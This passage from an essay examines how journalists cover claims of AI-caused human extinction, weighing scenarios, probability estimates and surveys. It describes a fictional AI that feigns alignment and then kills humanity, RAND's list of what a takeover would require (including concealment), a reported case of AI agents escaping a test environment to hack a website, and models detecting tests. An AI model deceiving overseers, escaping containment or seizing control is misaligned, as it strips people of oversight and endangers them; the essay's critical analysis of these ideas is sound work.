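This explanation includes no dates, villains or weapons, but people can still use evidence to debate it. Greenberg pointed out that AI models had become much better behaved from one generation to the next. Soares answered that this doesn't settle the matter, because an AI with the right drives and an AI with slightly wrong ones would both behave well in training. He thinks the odd cases are more informative, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions although they can state that they shouldn't. People can disagree about how much those cases prove.

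Soares gives much less detail about the last step, in which AIs use up the world's resources and "we tend to die as a side effect". Many animal species have died out in roughly this way, because people wanted the land. An interviewer could ask which resources the AIs would take, how quickly, and why people couldn't move or fight back. Answering these questions wouldn't require Soares to predict an exact sequence of events.

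### What AI 2027 and the book's story can show

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo discussed with Ross Douthat, does describe how humans go extinct in the darker of its two endings. Douthat's listeners didn't hear how, but Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the passage. An AI called Consensus-1 behaves so well that its makers seem to have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. It then covers more and more of the Earth with factories and solar panels, until in mid-2030 it decides that the remaining humans are too much in the way. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors.

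AI 2027 properly answers the question of how AI would kill everyone. It gives a motive and a method, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors use the drones to address the problem of survivors. Because the story has dates, readers can compare its early parts with what has happened since it was published in April 2025. Critics can also say exactly where they think it goes wrong, for instance by arguing that the factories would still need human workers in 2030.

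A story can't show how likely any of this is. Its writers decide that the weapon works and the drones find everyone, so the AI's success in the story is no evidence that it would succeed in reality. A real attack could fail for reasons the writers never considered, and a real AI could also find an easier method that they didn't think of.

Writing such a story doesn't require much confidence in it either. According to Pinker, Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, which would mean that humanity will probably survive. In *Book Review*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Alexander counts himself among the many people in AI safety who are "uncertain and confused".

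The title has also caused some confusion. Pinker notes that when the scenario came out, 2027 was the "modal", or most likely, year, and the median dates were somewhat later. The mode and the median can be years apart. If an event has a 15% chance of happening in 2027 and a 10% chance in each year after that, 2027 is the most likely single year, but the event probably won't happen before 2031. Pinker mentions the modal year right after Alexander's odds of extinction and adds that it is about six weeks away. A hurried reader could conclude that *AI 2027* predicts the end of humanity in 2027, although people die in 2030 in the passage Pinker quotes.

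One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Marcus calls the book the best attempt he has seen to explain how AI could wipe out humanity, and praises it as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take the risk seriously. But he finds the part about extinction "weak" and "unconvincing".

A defender can reply that Sable is only an illustration, and that a flaw in one story leaves the other possibilities open. The arithmetic above supports this reply, but a speaker who treats every hole in the plot as irrelevant can't also use Sable to convince an audience that extinction is possible. Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Only the second is about the kind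 of events in the Sable story, and an invented example of an AI succeeding doesn't show whether a real one would.

### RAND's attempt to test the last step

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published an analysis of whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining the dangers of nuclear war, disease and climate change.

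Vermeer's team counted only complete extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that even a war that used every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors. They considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, but an AI could in principle make the planet uninhabitable on purpose. Vermeer calls all of these scenarios "immensely challenging" to carry out, but also writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all.

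The team also identified four things without which the AI would fail. The ending of *AI 2027*, as Pinker quotes it, includes some version of each:

| What the AI would need, according to RAND | What happens in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | It decides that people are in its way |
| Control of the physical systems involved | It has factories, weapons and drones |
| Human help, and concealment for long enough | It seems to be aligned, so people trust it |
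| The ability to carry on without people | Drones kill the last survivors |

The scenario therefore passes RAND's minimum test, but only because its writers gave Consensus-1 everything it needed. The table is more useful as a list of what someone would have to show before calling the story likely.

RAND's analysis has its own gaps. The team looked at only three dangers and treated extinction as something an AI would have to aim for, whereas Soares expects people to die as a side effect. People never set out to exterminate most of the species they have wiped out, so an AI's lack of such an aim would be less reassuring than RAND's list suggests. The list also describes an AI that has to act before people can stop it. An AI that had already taken permanent control would no longer need to hide and could take as long as it liked to find isolated survivors.

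Still, the project shows that demanding specifics can produce results. Although they had no superintelligence to study, three people found that one much-feared danger would probably leave survivors and that another has a particular weak point. A journalist whose guest mentions nuclear weapons can now ask how people far from any target would die. Some of the coverage made the work sound more experimental than it was. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three simulations, but Vermeer says that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician analysed three threats.

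### Assumptions in the academic papers

A reporter who wants something more rigorous than a story might turn to academic journals. For their review of papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 items. They removed duplicates and papers that didn't meet their criteria, and at least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81.

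They found that many of the papers define an AI beyond human control by traits such as consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. In one paper, AI develops motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The usual extinction argument doesn't depend on this assumption. Stockfish beats every human at chess without, as far as anyone can tell, being aware of anything. A reporter who relied on these papers might think the danger disappears if machines can't be conscious. Douthat was right to ask Kokotajlo whether consciousness was necessary.

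The reviewers also found that few of the papers consider infrastructure, politics or how people would react. The last step depends on these subjects, since RAND's list includes control of physical systems and the ability to manage without people. So Marcus's complaint about missing expertise seems to apply to part of the academic literature too.

But Bareis and colleagues go too far when they write that people can only judge how plausible these futures are, not prove or disprove them. That may be true of a whole scenario, but people can test some of its parts, as RAND did with nuclear war. The review also isn't neutral. They call some of the claims "alarmist" and want more attention on how companies and governments use AI today instead. They included only peer-reviewed papers published before their search, so they didn't examine *AI 2027* or Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though they acknowledge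 that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

### Sceptics' assumptions in late 2026

Sceptics also have to defend the steps in their own arguments, and those that depend on what AI can't do may go out of date quickly. Sceptics often assume that an AI can reach only the systems that people connect it to. In its summary of RAND's work, The Sociable says that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and granted it the power to make decisions. But in the summer of 2026, news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, which nobody had given them access to. Forlini calls this a tangible example of how AI can go rogue. Fortune reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, then signed an open letter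 asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

The incident shows that an AI can sometimes get access without permission, but not that it could run a factory or a laboratory. Breaking into a website is still a long way from controlling the systems on RAND's list.

The argument that people could just pull the plug is also weaker than it was, because unplugging a computer doesn't stop a program that has copies in thousands of other places. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This is a forecast, and reporters should ask Amodei for his reasons as they would anyone else. But sceptics who make the argument now have to explain how people would shut down an AI running in many places.

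Franzen's scepticism doesn't depend on AI staying weak. He worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill one another, and more capable AI would make that worry more serious. Marcus writes that machines aren't trying to take over the world "at least not at present nor anytime soon", but "nor anytime soon" is a prediction and needs as much support as Amodei's. Marcus's objection to the final step has held up better because it assumes that superintelligence already exists. We can learn a good deal from the attack on Hugging Face about whether AI agents stay where their makers put them, but nothing about how an AI would kill the last people on a remote island.

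## Do reporters ask where a stated probability comes from?

In the week that Jacob Coxon resigned, Axios listed Roman Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99% alongside around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton. In another article that week, Axios said researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction. The four men were talking about different outcomes and different periods, and their original remarks contain very little calculation. Listing the figures together makes them look more comparable and more carefully calculated than they are.

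### What each figure referred to

Hinton was reluctant to give a number at first. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity and whether one could put a number on it. He laughed and said it was somewhere between 0% and 100%, adding only that it was "not inconceivable". *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* reproduces the exchange because news articles often repeated those words without their context.

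Hinton had a figure by December 2024, when BBC Radio 4 asked whether his view of a possible AI apocalypse had changed and he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." NDTV reported this as the chance of human extinction within 30 years. In 2025 he gave the same range in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, but for the risk that AI will eventually take control, with no deadline. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* describes a conversation in which he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%.

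Extinction should be less likely than a takeover or catastrophic harm. Someone who gives much the same figure for all three is probably expressing a general level of worry. Hinton has called such numbers "just gut feelings". According to Fortune, he also told CBS that nearly all experts could agree that the chance of a takeover very likely lies between 1% and 99%.

Musk and Hinton have each cited the other when estimating the chance that AI will end humanity. At a summit in March 2024, Musk said there was some chance of this and that he probably agreed with Hinton about the odds. A year later, Hinton told CBS that he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Musk. Readers who see both names on a list may count them as two independent estimates, but neither man has explained how he reached the figure on his own.

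By October 2024, Musk was putting the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance* (2024). Quartz added a deadline of the end of the decade, which isn't in the sentence it quoted from Musk. The interviewer had mentioned that date in a question about how capable AI would become.

Amodei's 25% comes from a conference in September 2025, where Jim VandeHei of Axios asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Things can go really badly without humans going extinct. The two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. Either Amodei thinks such outcomes are impossible, or he was speaking loosely. VandeHei could have found out by asking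 what counts as "badly", but the article doesn't mention such a question.

Other outlets supplied their own definitions. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the phrase to cover existential risks, threats to societal systems and badly misused AI, while Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". Three months before the conference, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and listed Amodei's as 10–25%.

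The same article quotes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as saying that the underlying risk is "pretty high" but that he is optimistic because people become more likely to rally against a danger as it grows. Any probability he gave would depend on whether he accounted for that reaction.

Yampolskiy was the only one of the four who asked for a time window. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy all human civilisation. Yampolskiy replies, "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman picks a hundred years. Yampolskiy gives no number but argues that people would have to write the most complex software ever made with no bugs on the first attempt, and keep it that way for a century or more. The 99.99% is in Fridman's introduction, along with "many more nines". Yampolskiy's prediction also depends on people building superintelligence,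 and the bad futures he describes include one in which humans live on like animals in a zoo.

Business Insider reported the figure as a 99.9% chance of human extinction within a hundred years. Losing one nine makes survival ten times as likely, though the period matters more. Suppose that superintelligence exists and that the risk r is the same every year. Then:

1 − (1 − r)^100 = 0.9999, so r ≈ 8.8%

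Near-certain doom over a century can mean a risk of about 9% in any single year. Paul Christiano's one-year figure for a takeover was nearer 10% than 1%, so he and Yampolskiy could hold similar views about a given year, even though Yampolskiy's figure sounds much more alarming.

| Speaker and occasion | Outcome | Period | Basis he gave for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, BBC | extinction, according to NDTV | 30 years, according to NDTV | none in the quoted exchange |
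| Hinton, CBS | AI takes control | none | a "wild guess" |
| Musk, Riyadh | AI "goes bad" | none | none |
| Amodei, Washington | things go "really, really badly" | none | none |
| Yampolskiy, Fridman's podcast | civilisation destroyed | 100 years | complex software always has bugs |

Quiroz-Gutierrez, CBS News and Axios printed a percentage without explaining how the speaker reached it or pointing out that he hadn't said. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* did better, noting in one sentence that Musk had not elaborated on his method.

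### Where a probability can come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the possible ways to estimate such a probability. One is induction, which means estimating from past cases. For example, an insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Nobody has such records for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

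Another way to get a probability is to deduce it from a reliable model. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Scientists can similarly use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact. For AI, some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if they are right, the comparison doesn't show whether people could control the system.

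That leaves personal judgement, which people can organise by splitting the question into steps, surveying many researchers or having forecasters argue with one another. These methods can show what an estimate depends on, though they don't produce data about past extinctions. A reporter who hears "10%" can ask which of them the speaker used, and the answer is useful even if the number is only a feeling.

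### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith showed his working. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in April 2021, he estimated the probability of each of his six premises on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
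|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI agents that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
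| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith also gave reasons for his numbers. He put the fifth step at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, is far short of humanity losing all its power. But he thought the situation would look dire by then. For the fourth step, he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning, but doubted that every country and company would respond well.

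In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, but his note gives no new figures for the individual steps. A journalist can therefore cite his step-by-step calculation only for the 5% estimate, which he has abandoned.

His original figures show one way to get there. If it is certain that people will be able to build such agents and have strong incentives to do so, the first two steps become 100%. The other four, left unchanged, multiply to 9.9%. Much of his original optimism was about timing, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2021.

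Small changes to six probabilities can greatly change their product. Most people would struggle to say whether a vague claim about the future deserves 70% or 80%, but using 80% instead of 70% for all six steps raises the result from 12% to 26%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for his own steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

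Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated the probability of each step for the Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's figures. He got 3%, which he then adjusted to about 4%, and called the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. Reviewers of Carlsmith's draft disagreed far more. David Thorstad's overall figure was 0.00002% and Daniel Kokotajlo's was 65%.

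Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave similar probabilities for the first step, which concerns the date of powerful AI (75% and 77%). But Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones, and Kokotajlo gave 75%. They also disagreed widely about whether dangerous systems would go on to disempower humanity, at 0.5% and 95%. An interviewer speaking to both could therefore skip the date of powerful AI and ask about these two steps. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, so his 65% estimate must include something beyond these six steps, and the interviewer could ask him what it is.

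Adding steps can also lower the result, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps and still got about 5%. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false.

The probabilities of the steps may also depend on the same factor, such as how hard AI is to control. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of the six steps is 90% likely if it is hard and 50% likely if it is easy. The overall risk is then 53% in the hard case and 1.6% in the easy case, which averages to 27%. Someone who averaged each step first would use 70% throughout and get 12%. The 27% is the correct overall probability in this example, but it describes neither case well.

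In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates bases an analysis on this kind of uncertainty and gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates cares more about the spread of possible risks than about that figure, and concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. A headline writer could easily confuse this with the claim that the risk is 3%.

### Are such numbers good enough for policy?

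Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. People tend to trust a number more than a word such as "serious", because numbers usually come from some method. If the number is only a guess, people will trust it more than they should. Governments also owe the public an explanation when they restrict what people can do, and a forecaster's feeling that the probability is 10% doesn't provide one.

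A forecaster's good record in predicting elections isn't reason enough to trust their guess about extinction, because it can't show that they are good at estimating very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows them too but never gives a probability below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

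This is a strong argument against relying on the difference between 1% and one in a million. It does less to settle a dispute between someone who says 1% and someone who says 50%, but that dispute has a different problem, which is that success in predicting elections may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because stating a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment to the cause. Carlsmith similarly admits that most of the people he discusses the subject with were already concerned about it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but find them less persuasive and don't examine them. They think those who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers first.

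The main reply is that decisions under uncertainty need some probability, even if nobody says it aloud. Suppose a precaution costs C and would remove a fraction f of the risk of a disaster that would cost L. If the aim is to reduce expected losses, the precaution is worth taking when:

p × f × L > C, or p > C / (f × L)

A government that rejects a precaution is acting as if the probability of extinction is below the threshold at which the precaution becomes worthwhile, or as if the precaution wouldn't work. A risk researcher quoted by Marcus recommends starting from the threshold, because p(doom) matters only in relation to particular decisions. If a safety test is worth having at any risk above 0.1%, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% can agree on the test and stop arguing. The method is hard to apply to extinction because nobody agrees on how large the loss would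 be. If one counts everyone who might ever live, the loss becomes so large that almost any probability justifies almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be. This is sensible where such policies exist, but a ban on superintelligence would be justified only if the risk is fairly high, so someone has to judge whether it is. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement about the risk when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase it. One of their readers asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable.

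Both sides have reason to want forecasters to explain their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for a clear account of the process and the evidence, and anyone who compares an estimate with a threshold needs to know how far to trust that estimate. Explanations would also help people understand one another. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called her p(doom) of 15% techno-optimistic, a label Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve for a number about a thousand times lower.

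### How "half of AI researchers" gave 10%

Surveys seem to offer an alternative to individual guesses. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known ones. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Only some of the respondents saw each question.

AI Impacts asked 149 people how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. It asked another 162 people how likely the same outcome was to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

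In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin cited the second result in an essay for The New York Times. They wrote that AI Impacts had surveyed more than 700 academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. In a talk that month, Harris and Raskin shortened the claim, saying that half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because they can't control AI.

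The usual objection, that "half" meant about 81 people, is true but weaker than it sounds, because a random 162 of the 738 respondents can represent all of them fairly well, give or take about eight percentage points. A bigger problem is that 83% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and nobody knows how their views differ from those of the people who did. The respondents were also conference authors, many of whom didn't work for a leading AI company. The talk left out that the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

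Harari and his co-authors also used the higher of the two medians, which are inconsistent with each other. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the people whose question mentioned loss of control gave higher figures, which looks like another case of the conjunction fallacy. A reporter who quotes only one of the medians leaves out the best evidence that the wording affects the answers.

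The 2023 survey was much larger. AI Impacts received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%, and published them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The same pattern appeared:

| How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| from future AI advances? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| from human inability to control advanced AI? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
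| from future AI advances within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 17%. Both figures are correct, but an article should make clear which one it uses. IT Brew (2024) called 5% the "average estimate", which most readers would take to be the mean. The newsletter Impact AI gave both figures for the 100-year question, though it defined the outcome as extinction alone.

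BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* presented the 5% as the view of "over 1,500" researchers, as though they had all agreed on it. Business Insider reported "only a 5% chance" of extinction, next to Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Neither outlet told readers that the researchers disagreed widely, which may be the survey's most important finding.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers worried that the survey's results were biased towards alarm. They noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI. The funding is worth reporting, but the difference between the questions is stronger evidence of bias, because anyone can see it in the results.

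Reporters could have drawn a reassuring headline from the same survey. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Almost 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A respondent could give either answer and still see a 10% risk, if they believe the public worries about the wrong things.

### Forecasters who argued for months

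Most survey respondents never have to defend their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something more demanding in 2022, with a tournament that lasted several months. AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting events such as elections and wars, estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, give the results:

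| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The typical expert would support a precaution that is worth taking only if the risk exceeds 1%, but the typical superforecaster would not. Both would support a precaution with a threshold of 0.1%.

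Months of argument and a financial reward for persuading others changed few minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found no quantitative models, only the kind of speculation anyone might offer. In one scenario, AI would cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and would accidentally kill everyone. If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the specialists, because specialists often predict worse than trained forecasters. But superforecasters also need evidence, and in 2022 they had seen much less of what AI can do.

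A reporter who cites the tournament can at least explain what the participants were estimating, by what date, and why they disagreed. The September 2026 lists of odds included none of this information.

### The 3% who named extinction first

In an April 2026 Nature article on whether the warnings of AI doom are realistic, Elizabeth Gibney reported a much lower figure. Only 3% of AI researchers had named existential risk as their top worry. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) changed the meaning of this figure, because its headline implies that the other 97% aren't worried at all.

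The 3% appears to come from a survey by researchers at University College London, which Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted the answers by hand, and 3.4% of the 3,718 in the analysis mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

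People's biggest worries don't reveal how likely they think each danger is. Few homeowners may name fire as their top worry about their house, because the mortgage and the leaking roof come first, but most of them still buy insurance. Similarly, a researcher could see a 10% chance of extinction and name job losses as the top worry, because those seem almost certain. That researcher would count among both the 97% in the London survey and the worried half in the survey by Berkeley-based AI Impacts. Another researcher could name extinction first because it would be so terrible, but still put its chance at one in a thousand.

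The 3.4% also depends on how Karanam divided the answers into categories. Alignment and control of AI was a separate category with 4.0%, as were advanced AI with 2.0% and disempowerment with 1.0%. Together with existential risk these come to 10.4%, though the true share is probably a little lower because one answer could fall into several categories. Karanam acknowledges that more people worried about alignment and control than about extinction. But the title's question is whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat, and the answer, "our survey suggests not", is a stronger claim than a question about top worries can support.

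The survey is still good evidence about researchers' priorities. Without prompting, most thought first of what people do with AI, and any article that presents extinction as the field's main concern has to explain that result.

### What the newest surveys add

In a survey that first appeared in early 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts more directly about catastrophic risk, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about it. According to Intelligibberish, the experts fell into two groups, so an average can describe hardly anyone. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, so many were judging the danger without knowing a central part of the usual argument. A reporter therefore can't assume that an AI expert, worried or not, has studied the case for extinction.

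People who work on the subject give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The respondents are leading figures in a field that people usually join because they are worried, so the result shows what that community thinks and doesn't represent AI researchers in general. The 3% from London isn't a probability, so it can't be compared directly with these estimates.

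The typical summit attendee's estimate of a 25% risk by 2100 can give some context for Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Spread evenly, the 25% comes to about 4% per decade, which would make Hubinger much more pessimistic. But the attendees' median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2033, so they may expect most of the danger to come early, and their view could then be close to Hubinger's. To find out, a reporter would have to ask them how much of the 25% falls within the next ten years and how much of it is the risk of extinction.

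## Do reporters judge the speaker instead of the argument?

When a speaker doesn't explain where a percentage came from, the audience can still ask whether to trust the speaker. Some people reason that an insider must know, and others that an insider stands to profit. Neither line of reasoning requires examining how AI would kill everyone, and both are common in the coverage from September 2026.

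### Trusting the insider

Senator Bernie Sanders argued on the BBC programme Newsnight that you'd have to be a "moron" not to listen when experts say AI could cause human extinction, and he cited Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel prize. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) replies that Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that cognitive scientists find painful. He adds that drug developers are just as baffled when Demis Hassabis, another Nobel laureate, forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball is right that a prize doesn't make someone an expert on everything. But Hinton could be wrong about consciousness and right about extinction, since the usual extinction argument doesn't require conscious machines.

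Axios also relied on Coxon's inside knowledge. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, closes by calling him one of several people who have seen AI's peak capabilities up close and warn that "what they saw could end humanity as we know it". But Coxon told CNN the same day that current models aren't intelligent enough to do that, so his fear was about systems that nobody had seen.

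Writers also disagreed about how much of an insider Coxon was. He had worked in the industry for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) credits him with three years "at the lab", which puts all of that time at one company. The technology writer Bode (2026) says in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, barely long enough to learn the lunch menu. The joke leaves out most of his time in the industry.

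Deferring to an insider can still be reasonable. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, an essayist describes a friend who knows what is happening inside the AI companies. The friend has often been right when the essayist was wrong, has struggled with uncertainty for years, and doesn't show the biases that the essayist suspects in others. The essayist concludes that the chance of disaster, or even extinction, must be higher than it had seemed. Someone who watches Coxon on television for five minutes has much less to go on, because they know where he worked but not how often he has been right.

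Reporters can also be impressed by the number of insiders who agree. Columbia Journalism Review quotes Ezra Klein of The New York Times as saying that "person after person" from AI companies and government had told him that artificial general intelligence, which can match people at any mental task, was "really about to happen". They were not talking about extinction. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they reached the view independently.

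The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt gives a reason to doubt that the heads of AI companies reached their views on extinction independently. Her Freethink essay quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed the dangers of AI for many years. Habryka wrote in 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If so, a reporter who hears four company heads warn of extinction may be hearing the same argument four times. A shared source doesn't make the argument wrong (most biologists learned about evolution from similar textbooks), but the reporter would learn more by examining the argument than by finding another person to repeat it.

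### What Coxon could have witnessed

Gary Marcus's distinction, between what Coxon could witness and what lay outside his expertise, gives reporters a better way to use an insider. It can be applied to Coxon's statements one at a time:

| What Coxon said | Could he have observed it? | How could a reporter check it? |
|---|---|---|
| His colleagues' fear of extinction is sincere | yes, in the people he worked with | ask other staff; survey them |
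| Models know when someone is testing them | yes, in his daily work | read published tests; ask outside evaluators |
| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety | yes, but only for four months | ask people who stayed longer |
| AI may begin to improve itself within a year or two | only the early signs | ask for the trend behind the forecast |
| AI could mass-produce biological weapons | no | ask biologists and epidemiologists |

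In Grabien's *In the Immediate Future, There’s a Chance We Could All Die*, a clip from a television interview, Coxon says people reacted to Evan Hubinger's post with disbelief, as though nobody could work on a technology they considered so dangerous. He insists that Hubinger's fear is "completely genuine". Coxon had worked at the same company, so he could judge Hubinger's sincerity better than a viewer could. But even if everyone at Anthropic sincerely fears a pathogen, a reporter still has to ask a biologist whether it could kill everyone.

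Inside knowledge can also complicate a warning. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. This account describes how the race feels to an insider and gives a reporter something specific to ask Anthropic about.

According to Ball, CNN did ask Coxon in the interview to explain the scenario that could lead to extinction, and Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's agents. Ball thinks the interviewer should have said, "so that's it?" He writes that he could have made up the same story himself, since it required no inside knowledge. A more useful follow-up would be to ask what further abilities an AI would need to go from breaking into a website to threatening all of humanity.

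### The case against credulous coverage

Ball's version of the complaint is the hardest to dismiss because he accepts that both Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith. He is disturbed by how poorly equipped the media are to question them. He noticed that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number, and the fifteen articles examined earlier support his observation.

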